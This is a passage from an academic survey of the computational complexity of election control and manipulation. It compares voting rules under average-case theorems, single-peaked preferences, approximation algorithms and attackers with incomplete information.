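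In the second case, the outcome depends on who moves first. If the chair must move first and adds the voter who ranks p > a > b, the manipulators all vote a > b > p, and a wins by 27 points to 22. Adding the other voter fails in the same way.

Under Borda, control by adding voters and destructive manipulation are both in NP, but the problem in which a controller and manipulators compete is not in NP unless NP = coNP. Its complexity lies somewhere between coNP and coNP^NP, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues left the exact complexity open.

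### Several kinds of control at once

A chair may also combine several kinds of attack without any manipulators. In their work on multimode control, Faliszewski and colleagues let a chair add and delete candidates, add and delete voters, and bribe voters in a single attack, with a separate limit on each action. By default, p must be the only winner. They also consider a single budget for all these actions. This version is in P whenever the version with separate limits is, because the chair can try every way of dividing the budget.

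The complexity of most combined attacks follows from the results for the separate attacks. If a rule resists one attack, it resists every combination that includes it, because the limits on the other attacks may be zero. If a rule is immune to each attack, it is immune to all of them together, because the chair's actions happen one after another, and if p wins at the end but not at the start, some single action must have made p win. If one attack is easy to plan and the rule is immune to the others, the combined attack is also easy to plan.

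Attacks that are each easy to plan could still be hard to plan together. Under plurality, adding, deleting and bribing voters are easy to plan together. The chair adds as many supporters of the preferred candidate p as possible, then repeatedly deletes a supporter of whichever rival is leading, and finally bribes supporters of the leading rival to vote for p. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that easy attacks also stay easy when combined under Condorcet's rule, approval voting, maximin and every version of Copeland's rule, and they conjecture that the same is true of almost all natural rules.

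Llull's original proposal is an exception. Adding voters and adding candidates are each in P under this rule, but doing both is NP-hard. The voters elect one of themselves, so nobody wins unless the voters and the candidates are the same people. Officials therefore need the voters' names, which the other rules here ignore. Suppose that ten monks are both voters and candidates, and that 40 more could join. A chair who can add only voters has at most one way to make the two lists match, and so does a chair who can add only candidates. A chair who can add both can let any group of newcomers vote and run, and there are about 1.1 trillion possible groups.

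Immunity can also disappear when one of the combined attacks is partition. Suppose p has 50 approvals and c has 100 under approval voting, and the chair can add a spoiler d, who also has 100. Approval voting is immune to adding candidates, and no partition of p and c makes p win. But if the chair adds d and puts c and d in one group and p in the other, c and d tie and are both eliminated, so p wins.

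### Reading separate results as a guide to safety

A rule that resists one attack also resists every combination that includes it, but a chair with an extra tool can still do everything that a chair without it can do. Suppose that under plurality p trails by 300 votes, and that the chair may add up to 500 voters and 20 spoilers. Planning the best use of both is NP-complete, but the chair needs to solve that problem only if adding voters is not enough. If the pool holds 400 of p's supporters, the chair can ignore the spoilers and find a winning plan by counting.

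Faliszewski and colleagues explain why a stronger chair can face a harder problem. The stronger chair must decide whether any plan in a larger set works, which is a different question from the weaker chair's. A designer reading a table of separate results should therefore look first for the easiest attack available to the chair.

Complexity also offers less protection against combined attacks when there are few candidates. For plurality, veto, Borda, maximin, Copeland's rule and many others, Faliszewski and colleagues showed that combining all five attacks is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates when votes are unweighted. They warn that their general algorithm would be difficult to use in practice and advise would-be attackers to design an algorithm for the specific rule.

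Separate results on control and manipulation also reveal little about elections in which manipulators oppose the chair. Control problems that are easy under the three rules above stay easy against hostile manipulators, but a designer cannot assume the same of other rules. Fitzsimmons and colleagues left open how hard such contests are under Llull's, Copeland's and Schulze's rules, and whether the problem reaches the second or third level of the hierarchy for any of them. Even when it is easy to compute whether the chair has a winning plan, there may be none, because opponents with enough votes can defeat every choice the chair could make.

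## Are the hard instances common enough to protect an election?

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard attack is hard to plan in some elections, but an organisation wants to know whether its own election is one of them. Most theorems about how often hard cases arise concern manipulation by voters, and their arguments may not apply to control by a chair.

### Elections with two contenders

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that manipulation is easy when the manipulators could elect either of exactly two candidates and ranking a candidate higher does not hurt that candidate. A program can find the two by testing every candidate in turn. So if more than 1% of manipulable elections meet both conditions, no rule whose winners can be computed quickly can make 99% of manipulable elections hard to manipulate.

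To see how many elections meet these conditions, Conitzer and Sandholm generated ballots as noisy copies of a "correct" ranking. Each ballot agreed with that ranking on any given pair of candidates with a fixed probability, and they redrew any ballot whose preferences were cyclic. They drew 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. With three candidates, one manipulator and 60% agreement, the share that met the conditions approached 100% under every rule they tested as the number of other voters grew into the hundreds. With 50% agreement, which makes ballots completely random, the share still exceeded 70% under every rule. With five candidates, it approached 100% under every rule except the single transferable vote, for which their test was crude.

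They also looked for ways around their result. One is to pick two candidates at random and elect whichever of them wins their pairwise contest. No voter can gain by misreporting preferences under this rule, but with ten candidates even a Condorcet winner is elected only one time in five. A chair can also still change the outcome of the pairwise contests by adding voters.

The same reasoning extends to voter control, although the paper does not discuss it. Suppose that only p and one rival, c, can win, whichever voters the chair adds. Under a scoring rule or approval voting, the chair can then sort the pool and add the ballots that give p the largest advantage over c, up to the limit. The exact-cover puzzle under approval voting does not arise here because it requires many rivals with equal scores.

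Under plurality, an election with two contenders is easy to manipulate but can still be hard to control by adding candidates. In the elections that make this kind of control hard, only p and c can ever win, but the chair still has to find the right combination of spoilers to add.

### How many attackers it takes

*Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) tests a greedy method on weighted elections with a fixed number of candidates. The manipulators vote in order of decreasing weight, each ranking their preferred candidate p first and the currently strongest rival last. Consider a veto election with three candidates, where a registered voter of weight 6 vetoes p and the manipulators have weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. For p to at least tie for first, the vetoes against each of the rivals a and b must have a total weight of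 at least 6. The greedy method puts 7 against one and 5 against the other, so it fails, although 3 + 3 against one and 2 + 2 + 2 against the other would work. If the registered voter had weight 5, the greedy method would succeed.

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that such failures are rare for every scoring rule that gives last place fewer points than any other place, including veto and Borda. Their proof uses a "junta distribution", a random way of generating elections meant to concentrate on the difficult ones. Among other things, the problem must still be NP-hard when restricted to elections the distribution can generate, and neither "yes" nor "no" may be too rare an answer. They hoped that a method that does well on such elections would do well on most others, but later conceded that nobody had proved this.

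Their next paper, *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (2007), avoids the problem by comparing the number of manipulators with the number N of other voters. It assumes a scoring rule, a fixed number of candidates and independent ballots. A coalition much smaller than √N almost never affects the result. The paper also considers coalitions that are much larger than √N but still a small share of the electorate, with all ballots drawn from the same distribution. If several candidates share the highest expected score, the manipulators can almost always elect any of them but nobody else. If one candidate alone has the highest expected score, that candidate almost always wins whatever the manipulators do.

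In a Borda election with three candidates and 10,000 non-manipulating voters who rank at random, √N is 100, and the difference between two candidates' totals has a standard deviation of about 141 points. Four manipulators can overcome a lead of at most eight points. Four hundred can gain 600 points on each rival for their preferred candidate p, by ranking p first and dividing their second places equally, so they can elect almost anybody. But if the other voters favour one candidate by an average of 0.1 points per ballot, that candidate leads by about 1,000 points, and even 400 manipulators usually can't change the winner.

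Only coalitions whose size is close to √N fall outside these results. For the rest, a program can almost always decide whether p can win without searching for ballots.

Part of this argument also applies to voter control, because k extra ballots can change a gap by only a limited number of points, whether manipulators write them or a chair picks them from a pool. Deleting k ballots has the same limited effect. So under any scoring rule the theorem covers, a chair who may add or delete far fewer than √N voters can almost never change the result.

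Spoiler candidates have no such limit. If 10,000 voters rank four candidates at random under plurality and three of the candidates are standing, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of about 82 votes. Adding the fourth typically shifts that gap by about 41 votes, so one added candidate can matter as much as dozens of added voters.

Nor do these theorems reach the hard cases of candidate control, which need a growing slate, because they fix the number of candidates.

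### How often one voter can gain

Another group of theorems strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by estimating how common manipulable elections are. They concern one voter who wants any result they prefer to the one they would get by voting honestly, and they assume that all rankings are equally likely and that the rule always picks exactly one winner.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied how often a random voter gets a preferred winner by replacing an honest ballot with a random one. They proved that, with three candidates, the probability shrinks no faster than 1/n as the number n of voters grows, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. But with three candidates a voter has only six rankings to try, so the theorem concerns how often manipulation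 is possible, not how hard it is to compute.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more candidates for neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. Let n be the number of voters, k the number of candidates (at least three), and ε the share of all possible elections in which one would have to change the winner to make the rule impossible to manipulate. They proved that a random election is manipulable with probability at least

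ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶).

Choosing a random voter and shuffling four neighbouring candidates on that voter's ballot successfully manipulates the election with a probability that has a similar lower bound.

Because the formula is a polynomial, the theorem shows that manipulable elections cannot become exponentially rare. But the bound is too small to be useful for a real election. With 100 voters, five candidates and ε = 0.1, it is about 10⁻³⁰⁴. There are only about 10²⁰⁸ possible elections of that size, and the original theorem guarantees that at least one is manipulable, which is already a larger proportion than the bound. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to optimise the figures.

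Friedgut and colleagues gave reasons why hardness might still protect an election despite such results. Real votes are far from uniformly random, and there may be only a few voters who can find a manipulation efficiently while most cannot.

None of these theorems covers control, and an equally general theorem is impossible for at least one type of control. Under approval voting and Condorcet's rule, adding candidates can never make a losing candidate p the sole winner, so the chance of success is zero even though neither rule resembles a dictatorship.

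### What experiments add

The theorem about √N does not settle the case of coalitions of critical size, which Walsh studied in experiments on the veto rule. He found that a coalition's chance of electing its candidate rises smoothly as the coalition grows, and that manipulation remains easy to compute even near the critical size. To find hard elections, he had to make the other votes strongly correlated, so that the rivals were exactly balanced before the manipulators voted. Adding one random voter to such an election made it easy again.

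An example with 30 manipulators whose weights go up to 1,000 shows why hard cases are so scarce under veto with three candidates. A table of the totals they can reach has fewer than a million entries, so a computer can fill it quickly. There are also about 537 million ways to divide the coalition but at most 30,000 different totals, so an exact split usually exists if the coalition's total weight is even. The weights in a company with billions of shares could make the table too large to be practical, but those in a committee or a parliament could not.

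Walsh's test elections for the single transferable vote, almost all of them easy, included real elections as well as random ones.

Jörg Rothe and Lena Schend ran similar experiments on control under plurality, fallback and Bucklin voting. Bucklin counts each voter's top choice, then the top two, and so on until some candidate has a majority. They found that programs could often solve the NP-hard control problems in practice. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) also reports that several experimental studies have solved many hard election problems efficiently on practical instances.

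In the worst case, veto with weighted votes is hard to manipulate and easy to control, but manipulation was also easy in Walsh's elections, so the difference disappeared in practice. Plurality is easy to manipulate and hard to control by changing the candidates. The experiments show that this protection against control is weaker than the worst case suggests, but a difference remains, because the chair still needs a search that may fail when there are many candidates, while a manipulator only has to count votes.

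The results of such experiments depend on the solver and the instance sizes chosen. A quick solution shows that the attack can be planned in practice, but a timeout may only mean that the program is poor.

### Single-peaked ballots

Most hardness proofs build elections from ballots that look unlike those real voters would submit. One standard model of more orderly preferences places the candidates on a line, for example from left-wing to right-wing. Ballots are single-peaked if every voter has a favourite position on the line and likes candidates less and less in each direction away from it.

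With three candidates in the order a, b, c, the ballots a > b > c, b > a > c, b > c > a and c > b > a are single-peaked. The other two are not, because they rank b last. With ten candidates, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked.

Walsh found that some hard manipulation problems stay hard on single-peaked ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues then showed in *The Shield That Never Was* that many hard problems of both manipulation and control become easy. In this model, the attacker knows the order of the candidates, and manipulators must also cast single-peaked ballots.

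Under plurality, when voters' preferences are single-peaked along a line of candidates, a voter who prefers a candidate to the nearest standing candidate on each side also prefers that candidate to everyone further away. A candidate's number of first places therefore depends only on those two neighbours. If 20 spoilers could join p and one rival, there are over a million possible slates but only 1,540 ways to choose three neighbouring candidates from the 22. The chair can move along the line, keep track of the last two candidates chosen, and find the slate with the fewest added spoilers on which nobody beats p. Control by adding or deleting candidates is in P in this setting.

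Under approval voting, single-peaked voters each approve an unbroken stretch of the line. In the hardness proof, every available voter approves p and three other candidates, and the chair has to choose voters whose triples do not overlap. If every stretch must contain p, at most two voters can have triples that do not overlap, one on each side of p, so instances that require the chair to choose more than two cannot arise.

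The chair can use a greedy method. For each rival to the right of p, from nearest to farthest, the chair adds just enough voters who do not approve that rival for p to catch up, always choosing those whose approvals extend least far to the left. The chair then adds the remaining voters whose approvals extend least far to the left until p has also caught up with the rivals on the left.

For example, let the order be a, b, p, c, d. Two registered voters approve only b, one approves only d, and one approves c and d. Four unregistered voters approve {p}, {b, p}, {p, c} and {p, c, d}. The method first adds the voter who approves {p}, because of c. It must then add another voter who does not approve d, and it chooses {p, c} over {b, p}. Candidates b, c, d and p each finish with two approvals, so p wins. No other pair of unregistered voters makes p a winner.

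Under Condorcet's rule, control by adding voters is NP-complete for general ballots but easy for single-peaked ones. On single-peaked ballots, p is the Condorcet winner exactly when p beats the nearest candidate on each side. No voter prefers both of these neighbours to p, so the chair has only three kinds of voter to choose from. If the chair can add at most 50 voters, there are at most 132,651 combinations of how many of each kind to add.

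So with unweighted ballots, the separations under plurality, approval and Condorcet disappear for these types of control, because both attacks are in P.

The result is different with weighted votes, as can be worked out by checking the three-candidate proofs given earlier. Manipulation under veto becomes trivial because nobody can veto the middle candidate. If p is in the middle, p always wins, and if p is at one end, all the manipulators should veto the candidate at the other end.

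Manipulating Borda with three candidates also becomes easy when votes are single-peaked. If p is in the middle, at most one rival can be ahead of p before the manipulators vote, and they can all rank that rival last. If p is at an end, only one single-peaked ballot ranks p first, so they all cast it. Weighted control by adding voters stays NP-complete, because the proof that it is hard under Borda uses only the ballots b > p > a and a > p > b, which are both single-peaked with p in the middle. Both attacks are hard without the restriction, so the restriction creates the separation between them.

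Weighted control under Condorcet's rule remains hard for the same reason, since every ballot in that proof fits the order a, p, b.

| Problem | Any ballots | Single-peaked ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, adding or deleting candidates | NP-complete | P |
| Approval, adding voters | NP-complete | P |
| Condorcet, adding voters | NP-complete | P |
| Veto, three candidates, weighted manipulation | NP-complete | P |
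| Borda, three candidates, weighted manipulation | NP-complete | P |
| Borda, three candidates, weighted control by adding voters | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Condorcet, three candidates, weighted control by adding voters | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Some manipulation problems also remain hard when every ballot is single-peaked. Suppose a rule gives 3, 1 and 0 points, and two voters, each of weight 5K, rank a > p > b and b > p > a. Both rivals then have 15K points and p has 10K. Manipulators with a total weight of 2K can bring p to 16K by ranking p first, so each rival can gain at most K without beating p. The manipulators must again split their weight equally, this time between the two rivals in second place.

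The single transferable vote also stays hard to manipulate when ballots are single-peaked. In the earlier proof, manipulators have to eliminate h in the first round by dividing their weight between a and b. The construction still works if h stands between a and b, which is the familiar situation of a centrist squeezed out from both sides.

A designer should not rely too much on either column. Perfectly single-peaked electorates are rare, and a single ballot that does not fit the order the other voters share breaks the assumption that these algorithms use.

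### Few voters, many candidates

With few candidates and unweighted ballots, control and manipulation are both easy. Elections with few voters and many candidates are less familiar, but Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, argue that they are common outside politics. A hiring committee of a few people may consider hundreds of applicants. A group of friends may choose among all the available holidays, and a search engine may combine the rankings of a few other engines. In each case somebody shortens the list before the vote, which gives them an opportunity for candidate control.

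Chen and colleagues found that, with few voters, it is easy to stop a candidate from winning by adding or deleting other candidates one at a time (destructive candidate control) under all the rules they studied. Making a chosen candidate win is harder, and the difficulty depends on the rule.

Under plurality, a small number of voters can make the chair's search easier. A spoiler who gets no first places has no effect, and with seven voters, at most seven spoilers can get any. A chair who could add any of 100 spoilers therefore never needs to add more than seven. There are about 17 billion sets of seven or fewer spoilers, so checking them all is long but feasible. For any fixed number of voters, the search takes polynomial time.

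Other rules remain hard to control even with very few voters. According to *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025), making p win under Copeland's rule is NP-complete with only six voters if the chair deletes candidates, and with eight if the chair adds them. Under Llull's rule, it takes ten voters for deletion and eight for addition. A single manipulator can plan a ballot under Copeland's rule in polynomial time, so manipulation can be easy and candidate control hard even in a committee of six, provided there are many candidates.

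Chen and colleagues also studied a chair whose every action affects a whole group of candidates. For example, a hiring committee that rejects one applicant for a weak publication record may have to reject everyone with a weaker record. Deleting such groups appears to be computationally harder than adding them, and even preventing a candidate from winning can then be hard with only a handful of voters.

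### Settling for a plan that is nearly as good

An attacker may not need to find the smallest change that works. If adding 100 voters is enough and the chair can add 300, a fast method that never uses more than three times the minimum will succeed. Approximation algorithms offer guarantees of this kind, which hold for every election, unlike the theorems on random elections.

*Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, by Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, measures a manipulation's success by how much it improves p's score relative to p's strongest rival. With weighted votes and a fixed number of candidates, a fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible improvement for every scoring rule in which first place earns more than second, including Borda.

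More concretely, their result means that if a successful manipulation exists, the algorithm finds one that works once the coalition gains an extra member, whose weight can be any fraction of the heaviest manipulator's, however small. If the heaviest weight is 500, an extra voter of weight 5 can be enough. Under Borda, then, hardness protects an election only against a coalition that has barely enough weight to succeed. For veto with an unlimited number of candidates, however, they proved that such a scheme would imply P = NP.

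*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies the standard control problems under plurality, approval voting and Condorcet's rule. Here the chair wants to make candidate p the sole winner with as few changes as possible.

Approval voting is vulnerable to good approximations. Suppose the candidates are p and the numbers 1 to 6, nobody has registered, and each unregistered voter approves everybody except the members of one subset. If the subsets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}, the first voter approves p, 4, 5 and 6. Candidate p wins alone exactly if each number is missing from at least one added ballot. Adding the first two voters gives p two approvals and each number one. Adding the first and third leaves 6 tied with p.

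The chair therefore has to cover all the rivals with as few subsets as possible. This is the Set Cover problem. A simple greedy method, which always takes the subset that covers the most uncovered rivals, works reasonably well. With 100 rivals, if the best plan uses ten voters, the greedy plan never uses more than 51. Bui and colleagues prove that in general a fast algorithm can come within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, and that no fast algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP.

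No such method exists for Condorcet's rule, unless P = NP. Bui and colleagues proved that finding any set of added voters that makes p win is already NP-hard, even if the chair may add as many as desired. Their election has 3k elements to cover, a candidate c, and these voters:

- k − 1 registered voters who rank the elements first, then p, then c
- 2 registered voters who rank p first, then c, then the elements
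- one unregistered voter for each subset, who ranks its three elements first, then c, then p, then the other elements

Every added voter prefers c to p, and p starts with a lead of only k + 1 over c, so the chair can add at most k voters. Candidate c thus replaces the limit on added voters in the ordinary problem. Fewer than k voters cannot make p beat all the elements, and k voters can do so only if no element appears in two of their subsets, so the subsets must form an exact cover.

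Deleting voters is just as hard to approximate, which is surprising because under most rules a chair who may delete everybody can always succeed by doing so. That doesn't work under Condorcet's rule, because nobody wins an election without voters.

| Rule | Manipulation | Hard constructive control problem | What a fast algorithm can guarantee for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | P | adding or deleting voters | within a logarithmic factor of the best plan |
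| Plurality | P | deleting candidates | within a factor of the number of candidates |
| Plurality | P | adding candidates | nothing, unless P = NP |
| Condorcet | P | adding or deleting voters | nothing, unless P = NP |

The guarantee for deleting candidates under plurality is almost worthless, because the chair can meet it by deleting everyone except p. Bui and colleagues also showed that, if a conjecture about random hypergraphs is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than the fourth root of the number of candidates.

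Approval voting and Condorcet's rule are vulnerable and resistant to almost the same types of control, but they differ when the chair can use approximation. A chair with resources to spare can often get round the hardness of control under approval voting, but approximation doesn't narrow the gap between easy manipulation and hard voter control under Condorcet's rule. These results still describe only worst cases. Brelsford and colleagues point out that a problem nobody can approximate in general may still be easy to approximate on most of its instances.

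### How often must a heuristic fail?

Defenders of hardness can cite a theorem that no fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem has a subexponential number of errors unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Subexponential means that, for every positive δ, the number of errors on inputs of length n is eventually below 2^(n^δ). *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) presents this theorem with two others, in which fewer errors have stronger consequences. If the number of errors grows no faster than a quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n), then every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. If it grows no faster than a polynomial, then P = NP.

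Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite the theorem on subexponential errors when they acknowledge that their own hardness results concern worst cases.

Hemaspaandra and Williams use padding to show that a program for an NP-hard problem can be wrong on only a tiny share of inputs. They start with any NP-hard problem and add a tail of m² + 2 ones to each instance of length m. In the new problem, the answer is "no" for every string without such a tail. The new problem is still NP-hard, because the tail can be added quickly. At length 112, only 10-bit instances followed by 102 ones can have the answer "yes". A program that always answers "no" is therefore wrong on at most 1,024 of the roughly 5 × 10³³ strings of that length.

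NP-hardness therefore puts no useful lower limit on the share of hard elections. Padding also shows that a harmless change in how the input is written can alter the error rate enormously. The sceptics' experiments and the theorems on heuristics do not contradict each other, because the experiments sample elections that people consider plausible, while the theorems cover every possible input, including a vast number that no election would produce.

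The theorems apply equally to every NP-hard problem, including controlling approval voting and manipulating Borda, so they cannot help a designer decide which of two hard attacks is more dangerous.

### When attackers do not know the ballots

In every result so far, the attacker knows all the ballots in advance. Real attackers have only polls, guesses and rumours. This lack of information is also an obstacle, and a faster computer does not remove it.

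Missing information can also make manipulation harder to compute. Conitzer and colleagues studied manipulators who are unsure how others will vote, and Procaccia and Rosenschein cite a result of this kind. Suppose one manipulator knows only the probabilities of the others' ballots. Deciding whether the manipulator can cast a ballot that gives p more than a given chance of winning is NP-hard for every rule under which weighted coalitional manipulation is NP-hard.

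The problem is hard because it requires deciding whether a manipulator's chance of success lies just above or just below the given level. With three candidates, a manipulator can simulate 10,000 elections for each of the six possible ballots and estimate each ballot's chance of success to within about one percentage point. Procaccia and Rosenschein used sampling to argue that all voting rules are open to this kind of manipulation in typical cases, although their argument depends on a conjecture about junta distributions. For scoring rules, Brelsford and colleagues suggest that manipulators with incomplete information should aim for the largest possible lead in the part of the election they know.

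Some attackers need more information than others. Under plurality, approval voting and Condorcet's rule, a coalition can support p on every ballot without knowing how anyone else votes, although it may not know whether it will succeed. A chair who wants to add voters under approval voting has to know whom each person in the pool approves. A chair who wants to add spoilers under plurality has to know how the voters would rank candidates who are not yet standing. Under these rules, control is harder than manipulation in both computation and information, and a lack of information may well stop a chair before the computation does.

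Small electorates offer the least protection of this kind. Chen and colleagues observe that people in a small group may know one another well enough to predict each other's votes accurately. A committee of six choosing among hundreds of applicants may therefore have to rely on computational hardness alone.
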